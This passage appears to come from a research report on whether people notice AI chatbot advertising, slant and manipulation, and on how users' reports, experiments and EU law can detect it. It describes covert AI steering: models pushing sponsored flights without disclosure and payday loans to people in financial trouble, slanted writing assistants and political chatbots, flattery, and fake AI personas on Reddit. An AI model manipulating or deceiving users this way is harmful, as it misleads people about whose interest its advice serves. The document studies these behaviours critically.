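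Between two thirds and seven eighths of the people who received ads noticed products or brands in the answers, but many of them did not think of these as advertising. One said, "I felt like it was just giving suggestions." Another had asked for a story and thought the mention of Marvel was relevant to it. These people had noticed the brand name, the clearest cue available, but had no reason to connect it with a payment, so they did not reach the recognition step in the sequence from exposure to coping.

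The researchers searched the chat records and found 27 people who asked about an advertised product, for example whether it was affordable. Someone curious about an ad on a web page leaves the ad to learn more, but a chatbot user asks the same chatbot that is promoting the product and may take its reply as independent advice.

In 2024, a few participants with more experience of chatbots recognized the advertising quickly because other chatbots didn't behave that way. ChatGPT now carries ads in 89 countries, so a brand name in a conversation is less unusual, and users may become either more alert to paid mentions or more used to them.

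In the version that ran on GPT-4o, the better of the two models, people rated unlabeled answers with ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads. When the ads were labeled, people found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. Each of the six groups had only about 30 people, so small differences in these ratings are unreliable. But if the pattern holds in commercial chatbots, companies lose some trust by labeling ads and may gain some by hiding them, until people find out.

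### Ads inside AI search summaries

Google's AI Overviews fall between a search page and a conversation. The user asks one question, and a written summary appears above the usual links. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a University of Georgia experiment, Liao, Sun and Evans (2026) tested whether 303 people recognized an ad in or around such a summary. They varied whether the ad had a sponsorship disclosure and which of four positions it appeared in.

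People were less likely to recognize the ad when it was inside the AI summary, even if it had a disclosure. Since the researchers assigned the positions at random, the position probably made the difference. Years of using search engines may have taught people to look for ads in the list of links, and the summary looks like the search engine's own answer. An ad in the middle of the summary may be as visible as the mid-page labels in Wojdynski and Evans's experiments, but the text around it makes it look like part of the answer.

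Lower recognition was also associated with a greater intention to buy. Advertisers may conclude that they should pay to appear inside the summary, and Liao and colleagues note the strategic importance of placement. The link between recognition and intention to buy is less certain than the effect of position, because people who already liked the product may have been less likely to see it as advertising.

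### Asking for a comparison first

Users may be able to protect themselves against some steering without recognizing it. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve AI models as assistants on a travel website that had a sponsorship deal with certain airlines. A simulated user wanted to fly to Mumbai, and the model could offer a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or another on a similar schedule for $500 to $700. The ten openly available models recommended the expensive flight in 46.9% of trials, and two older OpenAI models did so in 53.0%.

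In a second test, the user asked to book the cheaper flight. The ten open models still brought up the sponsored flight in 42% of trials, and in 72% of those cases they did not clearly disclose the sponsorship.

The researchers then had the user ask for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. This cut recommendations of the sponsored flight to 1.0% for the open models and to zero for the two OpenAI models. With both prices side by side, the models almost always recommended the cheaper flight. Users who routinely ask for a table get this protection whether or not they suspect promotion.

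The method worked under favorable conditions. There were only two flights, the table had to include both, and the main difference between them was a number. By contrast, a chatbot that picks three heat pumps from a hundred can leave a good competitor out of the table, and the "noise" column may be blank or contain the manufacturer's own figure. Most of the models tested were also small or old, so stronger ones might respond differently.

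A comparison also helps little when every option is bad. In another test, Maier and colleagues told the models to promote lenders of expensive short-term loans to a user who described being in financial trouble. The open models promoted such loans in 96% of trials and the two OpenAI models in all 200. A table of lenders would show the user which loan is cheapest, but she would still have to think to ask whether she should borrow at all.

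## Recognition of AI influence on opinions

A shopper who suspects a chatbot of favoring one heat pump can ask who profits from the sale. When a chatbot favors one side of a political question, usually nobody is selling anything, and people have no familiar category for it like "advertisement." They can call the chatbot biased, but people also use that word for honest mistakes and for opinions they dislike. A language model can also pick up a slant by accident, so there may be nobody who wants something from them.

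People may not recognize that they are dealing with an AI, or that it is trying to persuade them. Someone reading an online debate knows that the commenters want to change her mind but may not suspect that one of them is a program. A chatbot user knows that she is talking to an AI but may mistake its one-sided answer for neutral information.

### Writing assistants with a slant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had a writing assistant based on GPT-3, an early language model. Whenever they paused, the assistant continued their sentence in grey text, which they could accept word by word. For about half of these people, the researchers had instructed the assistant to argue that social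 media is good, and for the others, that it is bad.

People with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone. Their opinions in a survey afterwards also shifted, by about a fifth of a standard deviation in either direction. For example, 45% of those with the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those without an assistant.

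The researchers then asked whether the suggestions had been "balanced and reasonable". Only 10% of people disagreed when the assistant shared their opinion. When it contradicted them, 30% disagreed, but more than half still called its suggestions balanced and reasonable. Only about a third of people said the assistant had inspired or changed their argument when it shared their opinion, and about a fifth said so when it did not.

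The question probably missed some people who had noticed the slant, since a writer can see that every suggestion praises social media and still find each one reasonable. Nobody in the experiment used a neutral assistant, so it is unknown how often people would report a slant where there was none. The comparison between people who agreed with the assistant and people who didn't is also weak, because the researchers asked about earlier opinions only after the writing task, and the assistant had slightly shifted those answers as well. Someone whose opinion had changed during the task might have recalled holding the new one all along.

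Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told AIhub in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded". The persuasion knowledge model helps explain why. Suppose the woman with the failing boiler writes to her council about heat pump subsidies, and the assistant finishes one of her sentences with a worry about the cost. She accepts the words, and the worry becomes part of her own letter, so if asked who the agent was, she would name herself.

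Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch, Naaman and others ran two follow-up experiments with 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. People whose AI assistant favored testing ended up nearly half a point closer to its side, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their views shifted less, so the arguments can't account for the whole effect.

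Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. In the earlier experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant had accepted fewer suggestions, so this group probably included a larger share of opponents. That would tend to make a shift toward the assistant's side harder to detect, which makes the result more convincing.

About three quarters of the people with an AI assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most also denied that it had influenced their thinking.

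In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who wrote with a biased AI assistant shifted toward its side, and people without one did not. Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote did not reduce the shift, nor did telling others immediately afterwards.

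This is surprising because warnings had reduced persuasion by political chatbots by as much as half. The wording may have been too general. Science News likens the warning to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which would prompt a writer to look for errors rather than a slant. The act of writing may also help explain the result. Dolan reports that Williams-Ceci suggests people may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or have the assistant's arguments freshest in mind. None of these requires the writer to trust the assistant, so her opinions could still shift even if a warning removed that trust.

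### Chatbots that lean left or right

People noticed a slant more often when they talked with a chatbot about politics. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and assigned them to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot without telling them it might be biased. In one task, participants used the chatbot to learn about obscure issues. In the other, they played a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare, and the chatbot commented on their plan before they finalized it.

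The chatbots moved people even against their party's leanings. Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal one cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0.

Afterwards, 54% of the people who used a slanted chatbot said it was likely or definitely biased, far more than the share who found fault with the writing assistants. This may be because they were asked about bias directly and because American partisans are used to looking for bias in the news. The 54% includes only people whose chatbot was slanted, so part of it may reflect a general suspicion of AI.

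People who detected the bias changed their opinions about as much as those who did not. This is weak evidence that noticing is useless, because only about 100 people noticed, too few to reveal a moderate benefit. Those who noticed may also have differed from the rest in other ways that affected how easily they were persuaded. People who said they knew more than most about AI resisted somewhat better, but the difference was clear only among Democrats discussing conservative issues.

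Fisher and colleagues also had a newer AI model classify the persuasion techniques in the budget conversations. The slanted chatbots did not differ significantly from the neutral one in the techniques they used, and all of them often appealed to values and authority. A user looking for persuasion techniques would therefore have found about as many in the neutral chatbot as in the slanted ones. The slanted chatbots differed in emphasis, with the conservative one talking about the safety of citizens and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal one about a fairer society. To notice the slant, a user would have had to think of considerations the chatbot left out.

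On issues that liberals tend to support, the neutral chatbot also moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction. Nobody had instructed it to do this, so even a perfectly alert user could not have recognized an intention to persuade.

People with firm opinions seem to notice a slant mainly when it goes against them. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), chatbots with a concealed aim argued for higher or lower spending. Conservatives who talked to the chatbot arguing for less were more likely to reject its framing or change the subject to immigration or distrust of government. Liberals were more likely to resist the chatbot arguing for more. These people may have simply disagreed with the chatbot, without suspecting that someone had assigned it a position.

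Telling people that a chatbot is biased against their side can make them harder to persuade. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison studied 2,144 people who talked with a chatbot about a political misconception. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points among people who had read a strong message that the chatbot was biased against their party, and by 0.93 points among those who had read a milder version, which amounts to 28% and 23% less persuasion. Both messages reduced persuasion more than one that mentioned bias without giving its direction. Orchinik and Rand, by contrast, found no significant benefit from naming the chatbot's side.

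In this experiment the warnings protected a mistaken belief. A warning lowers people's trust in the chatbot whether or not its arguments are good, so someone could also use such warnings to keep the public believing a falsehood.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argues quietly

All these experiments gave people a political topic to write or talk about. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally into the conversation.

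The quiet chatbot moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation that another group had at the end. The quiet chatbot rarely had an opportunity to persuade. It brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in its group never encountered the subject.

At the end, participants rated on a five-point scale whether the service was "trying to persuade" them. The average rating was 0.13 points higher among people whose chatbot had covertly tried to persuade them than among people who had used the unmodified chatbot, and ratings of bias were 0.12 points higher. The comparison group let Velez and colleagues separate suspicion caused by the persuasion from suspicion people would have felt anyway, which was not possible in the studies of writing assistants.

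Being in the persuader's group raised the chance of encountering an argument for its assigned side by about 51 percentage points. If only the people who encountered such an argument because of their group became more suspicious, their ratings rose by about a quarter of a point on average (0.131 divided by 0.51). The group's average increase could reflect faint suspicion in many people or certainty in a few. For example, the average would rise by 0.13 if one person in fifteen raised their rating by two points and nobody else changed theirs.

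The group was also slightly less willing to keep using the service or recommend it, although its trust in the service did not fall. Participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive information, which may have made them more watchful than ordinary users.

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company may find it hard to persuade people both effectively and secretly just by changing a chatbot's instructions. The openly persuasive conversation was much more effective, but it also raised ratings of persuasion by 1.55 standard deviations. This is good evidence about a subject that users seldom bring up, but it is less reassuring about subjects they raise themselves. In the book-shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the chatbot had a large effect and most people reported no bias, because the conversation was already about the choice the chatbot was steering.

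### What users take for normal

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examined which chatbot behaviors people perceive as manipulative. They interviewed 34 regular users, all under 30, about 11 short scenarios. Each scenario had two replies to the same request, one with a manipulative feature and one without. The interviewer asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

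Thirty-one of the 34 participants objected when a chatbot answered a question about bedroom lighting by recommending products. The same number objected when a chatbot playing a Disney princess became sexual with a 14-year-old, and 29 objected when one posed as a licensed counselor. But only 17 saw anything manipulative in exaggerated flattery, and only 19 did in an answer padded to prolong the conversation.

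The product recommendation was easy to recognize because people have a category for it. Chatbots often flatter, agree and give long answers, so participants took this behavior for politeness or thoroughness. In one scenario, a user said she had stopped taking her medication, and the chatbot praised her courage. One participant called this reply "heart-warming" and felt deceived by it only when she read the more cautious one.

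That comparison made recognition much easier than it would be at home, where a user sees a single reply and nobody asks about manipulation. The rates are also uncertain. Shi and colleagues report that participants recognized 83% of the manipulative replies, but also that they recognized about 7.5 out of 11, or 68%. They report in one place that 17 people recognized flattery and in another that 25 did. Interviewers explained the tactic when a participant noticed nothing, and the higher figures may include people who agreed only after that explanation. By the higher count, 27 people recognized a politically slanted answer about an election, which is closer to the count for advertising than to the count for flattery.

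Some participants preferred the manipulative reply even after recognizing the manipulation. Eight of 25 preferred the flattering reply, compared with one of 31 who preferred the reply with the product recommendation. One participant described flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Under the 1994 model, this is a legitimate way of coping, but a person who enjoys a chatbot's agreement may not realize how it affects her later decisions.

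Warnings may also do little to reduce the influence of a chatbot that agrees with its user. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), the chatbot had instructions to treat whatever the user had done in a personal matter as reasonable and justified. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but did not reduce its effect on them. Like the writing assistants, the chatbot supported a view the user regarded as her own, so she had no outside claim to resist.

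### The covert experiment on Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-generated comments there without telling the users or the moderators. Willison notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the team reviewed the comments before posting them. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the bots posted more than a thousand comments, and their personas included a trauma counselor, a survivor of sexual assault and a Black critic of the Black Lives Matter movement.

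*How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyzes covert AI comments from a discontinued field experiment, apparently the one discussed here. About 65% of the comments claimed personal experience and 75% cited outside sources, both far more than is usual for human commenters. Someone who read a few hundred of the comments together might have noticed this pattern, but a single comment would have looked like it came from a well-read person with relevant experience.

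The researchers revealed the experiment themselves in an email to the moderators, as eWeek reports in *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, and no user's complaint seems to have exposed it. The moderators told the forum in late April 2025. Reddit said it had not known about the experiment, according to 404 Media's follow-up, *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university gave the lead investigator a warning but stood by its approval of the study, as Retraction Watch reports in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university also said the results would not be published.

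Reddit's software detected the AI accounts better than its users did. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* reports that automated spam filters shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their comments from other people without telling the account holder. That would leave 13 accounts, the number given in heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*. The filters may have reacted to signs of spam rather than to the arguments.

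Many readers may have suspected the comments without the moderators realizing it. Suppose people read the comments 10,000 times in all, one reader in ten thought a program had written the comment, and one in fifty of those readers reported it. The moderators would have received 20 reports in four months, scattered over many discussions and accounts, and could easily have missed the connection. Other suspicious readers may have stopped reading, or hesitated to accuse a stranger who said she had survived an assault, especially on a forum with strict civility rules. Readers also could not report comments that the filters had hidden from them.

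People come to this forum to have others try to change their minds, so users had no reason to complain about the persuasion itself. Readers recognized the comments as persuasion but could not know that the survivor and the counselor did not exist. The moderators objected to this, writing that "people do not come here to discuss their views with AI", as quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025).

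### Recognizing an AI and recognizing persuasion

The Reddit users were in the opposite position to the participants in the experiments, who knew that they were using AI.

| Study | Did people know they were dealing with an AI? | What they might fail to recognize | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Yes | A slant in writing suggestions | 10% or 30% noticed, depending on their own view |
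| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, in Science News | Yes | A slant in writing suggestions | About three quarters called them balanced |
| Fisher and colleagues | Yes | A chatbot's political bias | 54% noticed |
| Velez and colleagues | Yes | Occasional arguments in everyday chats | Suspicion rose by 0.13 points out of 5 |
| Shi and colleagues | Yes | Manipulative features of a reply | From about half to 91% noticed most types |
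| Reddit experiment | No | AI authorship and false identities | Unknown |

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about both kinds of recognition in their experiment with a campaign's chatbot. In every group, 98% to 99% of people said they had talked with an AI, including those who saw no label. Nearly 30% of the people without a label remembered seeing one. People already knew they were talking with an AI, which probably explains why the label neither reduced persuasion nor made them more aware of it.

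The wording of the question mattered here too. Even people who saw no label leaned toward agreeing that the chatbot had tried to persuade them. But when the whole sample rated their agreement out of 7, the average was only 2.8 for the chatbot having tried to manipulate them and 1.85 for feeling deceived. A researcher who asked only about manipulation would have concluded that people had noticed very little.

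Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system such as a chatbot. This experiment suggests that such a notice does little for people who have opened a chatbot themselves. Readers of a forum could learn much more from it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that their results do not cover posts in feeds, where people may not know who or what wrote them. They also cite research in which labeling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But many of the Reddit comments relied on experiences that no program could have had, and a label would have given readers a reason to discount those comments.

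## What people's reports can and cannot show about AI influence

A company or regulator could ask users whether a chatbot had tried to influence them, but users may miss real attempts or report ones that never happened. How much anyone can learn from their answers depends on both how often they say yes when the chatbot did try to influence them (the hit rate, *H*) and how often they say yes when it didn't (the false alarm rate, *F*).

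### Measuring how well people tell steering from its absence

Psychologists combine the two rates in a measure of sensitivity called *d′* ("d prime"):

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

The function z converts a share of people into a position on a bell curve. Suppose people's suspicion after a conversation follows a bell curve, and they report bias only if their suspicion exceeds a threshold. If half of them report bias, the threshold is at the average, and z is 0. If about 16% do, the threshold is one standard deviation above the average, and z is −1. If steering raises suspicion, the whole curve shifts upward and more people exceed the threshold. The size of that shift, in standard deviations, is *d′*. It is zero if people report bias equally often with and without steering.

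Salvi and colleagues did not calculate *d′* for their book-shopping experiment, but we can calculate it from the rates they published. The hit rate was 22.3% when the assistant openly promoted sponsored books and 14.6% when it concealed its intent. The false-alarm rate, *F*, can be approximated by the 10.7% of participants who reported bias after using the neutral assistant, which only put a sponsored book first.

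By these figures, people reported bias when their suspicion passed a threshold 1.24 standard deviations above the average suspicion of the neutral assistant and 0.76 above that of the openly persuasive one. The difference, *d′*, is 0.48. For concealed persuasion, *d′* is 0.19.

Both values are low. If we picked at random one person who used the openly persuasive assistant and one who used the neutral assistant, the first would be more suspicious 63% of the time with a *d′* of 0.48, and 55% of the time with a *d′* of 0.19. If people could not tell the assistants apart, the figure would be 50%.

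Unlike a hit rate, *d′* separates people's ability to notice steering from their readiness to report bias. If people became readier to report it, so that 30% did so even after a neutral chat, a *d′* of 0.48 would correspond to a hit rate of 48%. The hit rate would have more than doubled without anyone becoming more perceptive. Something similar may have happened in the labeled condition, where 39.9% reported bias after a warning. Nobody received the warning and then used a neutral assistant, so we don't know how many would have reported bias without being steered. The same gap prevents us from calculating *d′* for the experiment by Werner and colleagues, in which 61% noticed steering.

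Putting a sponsored book first is a mild form of steering, so 10.7% is probably a little too high for *F*. People who reported bias in that condition named sponsored books 37.6% of the time, while random guesses would have been right about 20% of the time. Perhaps a fifth of these people had noticed the placement. Excluding that fifth would lower *F* to about 8% and raise the two values of *d′* to 0.62 and 0.33.

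The value for concealed persuasion could also be zero, because 14.6% is not significantly different from 10.7%.

### What one report is worth

The chance that a report is correct also depends on how common steering is. Suppose chatbots openly steer 50 of 1,000 users. About 11 of those 50 would report bias, but so would about 102 of the other 950, so only 10% of the reports would be correct. If the chatbots concealed their intent, 7% would be correct. If chatbots steered half of all users, 68% of reports would be correct with open persuasion and 58% with concealed persuasion.

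A report of open persuasion doubles the probability that the chatbot steered that conversation, from 5% to 10%. If the user reports nothing, the probability falls only slightly, to 4.4% with open persuasion and 4.8% with concealed persuasion.

A user's report that a chatbot steered them can justify examining the chatbot's instructions and records, even if the report has only a one-in-ten chance of being correct. An investigator who finds nothing loses some time, but if a company has written the steering into the instructions, it affects everyone who uses that version, so one correct report can expose thousands of cases.

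Nobody can investigate 113 reports for every 1,000 conversations, so investigators need a way to choose among them. Asking people which product the chatbot favored would help. In the book-shopping experiment, people who noticed open persuasion usually named the right books, but the promoted books differed between participants, so the reports could not converge on one title. A heat pump manufacturer would pay to have the same pump promoted to everyone, so twenty reports naming that pump would be stronger evidence than twenty general complaints about bias. They would still not be proof, because people might also name a pump that the chatbot often recommends for good reasons.

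In ordinary use, people must also take the trouble to complain without being asked. Suppose a shop's chatbot talks with 200 customers, and one in fifty of those who suspect bias complains. If the chatbot openly steers every customer, the shop has a 41% chance of receiving no complaints. The chance is 56% if the chatbot conceals its intent and 65% if it is neutral. A manager who receives no complaints therefore learns very little about whether the chatbot is steering customers.

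If the shop had instead asked all 200 customers and every one had denied noticing bias, the manager should first suspect a problem with the question. About one person in ten was suspicious of even the neutral assistant, so roughly 21 of the 200 should have said yes.

### Comparing groups

Researchers can learn more from people who are poor at detecting persuasion if they have reports from many of them and a comparison group. A company could randomly assign users to either the chatbot it plans to release or the same chatbot without any instruction to promote products. Both groups would report some false alarms, so a difference in how often they report persuasion would come from either the instruction or chance.

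The table shows roughly how many people each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if researchers accept a 5% risk of finding one where none exists. It uses the rates from the book-shopping experiment.

| Assistant compared with the neutral one | Reported bias | People needed per group | Chose a sponsored book | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open persuasion | 22.3% against 10.7% | 160 | 61.2% against 26.8% | 32 |
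| Concealed persuasion | 14.6% against 10.7% | 1,140 | 40.7% against 26.8% | 180 |

Salvi and colleagues, with about 400 people in each group, detected the open persuasion from participants' report rates but not the concealed persuasion. Missing the concealed persuasion is unsurprising, because a study of that size would detect a 3.9-point difference less than 40% of the time. They detected both kinds from participants' choices. Researchers who can count choices need only about a fifth or a sixth as many participants as those who rely on reports.

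Either comparison requires a version of the chatbot that does not steer users. A company can usually produce one by deleting an instruction, but outsiders cannot. They could compare two companies' chatbots instead, but they would learn less because the chatbots have different users. If a chatbot became slanted during training, even the company may not have a neutral version. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, for example, the chatbot that was supposed to be neutral also changed people's opinions on some issues.

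### Why it is still worth asking people

Counting choices works only if researchers know which choices to count. Salvi and colleagues knew because they chose which books were sponsored. A regulator examining an unfamiliar chatbot may not know whether it favors a brand, a lender or its own maker's subscription. Users' reports can help the regulator decide what to check, even if most users notice nothing.

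Some users know things that no record of the conversation shows. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman that a certain pump is noisy, but her neighbor has had that pump for two years and she has never heard it. An auditor who read only the conversation would see a sensible warning.

People's own views also matter in judging whether the influence was acceptable. Two readers may choose the same book after the same enthusiastic description, with one grateful for the recommendation and the other feeling tricked. A count of choices would not show this difference. Some of the people Shi and colleagues interviewed preferred a flattering reply even after recognizing the flattery, and a researcher who classed all flattery as harm would be overruling them. But approval is weaker evidence when people don't know what the chatbot left out.

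Reports also take little money or effort to collect. A company can put one question at the end of a chat, whereas an experiment that measures what people do may need thousands of participants and elaborate cover stories. This makes reports a reasonable first step, provided the company does not then use them as its only standard of success.

### Selecting for persuasion that nobody notices

People notice clumsy persuasion more readily than skilled persuasion. If a company discards every version of its chatbot that draws complaints, it will keep the honest versions but also, perhaps unintentionally, those that persuade without arousing suspicion.

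The book-shopping experiment supports only part of this argument, because concealment also made the assistant less influential. Compared with the neutral assistant, open persuasion produced 34.4 more sponsored choices and 11.7 more reports for every 100 people, or one extra report for roughly every three extra sponsored choices. Concealed persuasion produced 13.8 more sponsored choices and 4.0 more reports, or one extra report for every three and a half. These ratios are similar, so people seem to have noticed the concealed assistant less often mainly because it persuaded less.

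It did so partly by giving up tactics that seem to have worked. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between how the assistant treated sponsored and unsponsored books.

| Tactic | Open persuasion | Concealed persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Tying sponsored books more often to the reader's tastes | 65 | 33 |
| Adding more caveats to unsponsored books | 55 | 38 |
| Describing unsponsored books more flatly | 42 | 8 |

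In the researchers' statistical model, changes in tactics account for 11.8 points of the 20.5-point drop in sponsored choices. But the AI models were only told to be subtle. Nobody had trained them to be both subtle and persuasive, or tried hundreds of versions to find the best.

Suppose a company did, and found a version that led 55% of people to choose a sponsored book while only 12% reported bias. From this imaginary version and the three real ones, the company first discards any that more than 13% of users report as biased, which removes the openly persuasive assistant and the concealed one. It then keeps whichever remaining version sells the most sponsored books, which is the imaginary one.

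Used alone, the complaint rule would have kept the neutral assistant in first place, with the fewest reports, and the sales rule would have favored the openly persuasive assistant, which is easier to catch. The danger comes from combining the rules, which many companies have reason to do because they want both satisfied customers and revenue. Nobody has shown that a version as influential and inconspicuous as the imaginary one exists, but a company that tracked only complaints would not find out if it had built one.

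### How Google DeepMind tests for manipulation

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025, mainly by measuring changes in people's beliefs and behavior. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. A third read information cards that favored one side, and the rest discussed the subject with the model, which had a hidden goal of persuading them.

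The researchers told one version of the model to use particular manipulative tactics. They gave the other version only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. They then used several kinds of evidence:

- **Beliefs.** Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after.
- **Actions.** Participants could sign a petition or ask to see an adviser, and could give up part of a bonus for a donation, an investment or a supplement trial. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants did not know that.
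- **Transcripts.** An AI judge searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency.
- **Impressions.** Participants rated the model on qualities such as knowledge, objectivity, helpfulness and repetitiveness.

A low rating for objectivity might reflect a suspicion of bias. But when Akbulut and colleagues describe these ratings, they do not mention one for whether the model had tried to manipulate the participant.

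Ratings of this kind can even draw attention to the wrong subject. Compared with the information cards, the model was least effective on health, where participants also found it less knowledgeable, less helpful and more repetitive. It may have persuaded fewer people because it was dull. A company that looked only at the ratings would have worried most about the subject on which the model had the least influence. The comparison slightly understates the model's influence on health, because the cards on that subject were unusually persuasive.

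The transcripts were also an imperfect guide to influence, because more manipulative tactics did not always mean a larger effect. The judge found at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of replies from the version told to use them and 8.8% from the other version. On public policy, the two versions did not differ significantly in how they affected people's beliefs or actions. On some measures in finance and health, the version told to manipulate was more effective.

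Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in people's beliefs and actions, while disparaging other groups and making participants doubt their surroundings correlated with more change in beliefs. These correlations do not establish which tactics work, because the model may have used guilt when people were already resisting. They do suggest that an AI judge could share a weakness of human reports if it counts heavy-handed tactics that put people off and misses milder ones that persuade them.

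DeepMind could easily add a question about manipulation to its experiments, but this would give a hit rate without a proper false alarm rate, because the comparison group used slanted cards and nobody talked with a neutral chatbot. A single false alarm rate might not be enough either, because people's readiness to report manipulation may also vary between countries. Results for Indian participants differed significantly from those for British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons.

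### What EU law says about unnoticed influence

Under European Union law, AI manipulation can be illegal even if nobody notices it. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The first ban covers AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must be intended to substantially distort people's behavior, or actually do so, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

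Lawmakers amended the EU's AI Act in 2026. Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on December 2. The amendments keep the law's main provisions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

A company cannot defend itself just by showing that people knew they were being influenced. *Recital 29* of the European Commission's Act explains that the ban also covers techniques people are aware of but cannot control or resist. Deciding whether someone was unable to resist will be difficult. Most people who saw the "Sponsored" labels in the book-shopping experiment still chose a sponsored book, and their choices alone do not show whether they were unable to resist or were persuaded.

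The fullest official interpretation is in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). According to the guidelines, subliminal techniques can influence people who remain unaware of the influence, how it works or how it affects their decisions. Most of the examples involve images or sounds too brief or faint to notice, but one is misdirection, or drawing attention to some content so that people overlook other content. A chatbot that praises one pump at length and barely mentions its rivals does something similar, but the guidelines don't bind courts, so a court could decide that this is not subliminal.

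The European Commission also holds that no human needs to have intended the manipulation. An AI system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they can help it "game" training based on human feedback. This would matter for a company that had selected a manipulative chatbot by accident. The guidelines make an exception for incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate precautions against significant harm.

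Authorities can act when the distortion is likely, even if it has not yet happened or its victims have not noticed it. They judge how likely it is from the circumstances, scientific knowledge and any information about how the system affects behavior. They normally consider the system's effect on an average member of the group concerned. A randomized comparison of what people choose would be useful evidence, and a lack of complaints would not contradict it.

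A complaint can still start a case, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may file one, even if the system did not affect them. A consumer group, for example, could run an experiment and complain on behalf of users who had noticed nothing. Authorities can also act on their own initiative.

The requirement of significant harm is a bigger obstacle. The guidelines exclude lawful persuasion, in which people know about the attempt to influence them and can choose freely, and they do not treat advertising as manipulative in itself. A chatbot that steers someone to a slightly worse novel, or even a somewhat overpriced heat pump, would probably not cause enough harm. One that steers a person in financial trouble toward a ruinous loan might cause enough, and could also violate a separate ban on exploiting people's economic situation. EU consumer law does not require significant harm, so it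 could apply to some milder commercial cases.

Political influence fits the guidelines less easily. They mention how people form opinions and beliefs, but the main harms they list are physical, psychological, financial and economic, sometimes combined with broader harm to society. A writing assistant that shifts its users' views on school testing would be hard to place in any of these categories. Consumer law would probably not help those users either, because nobody has sold them anything.
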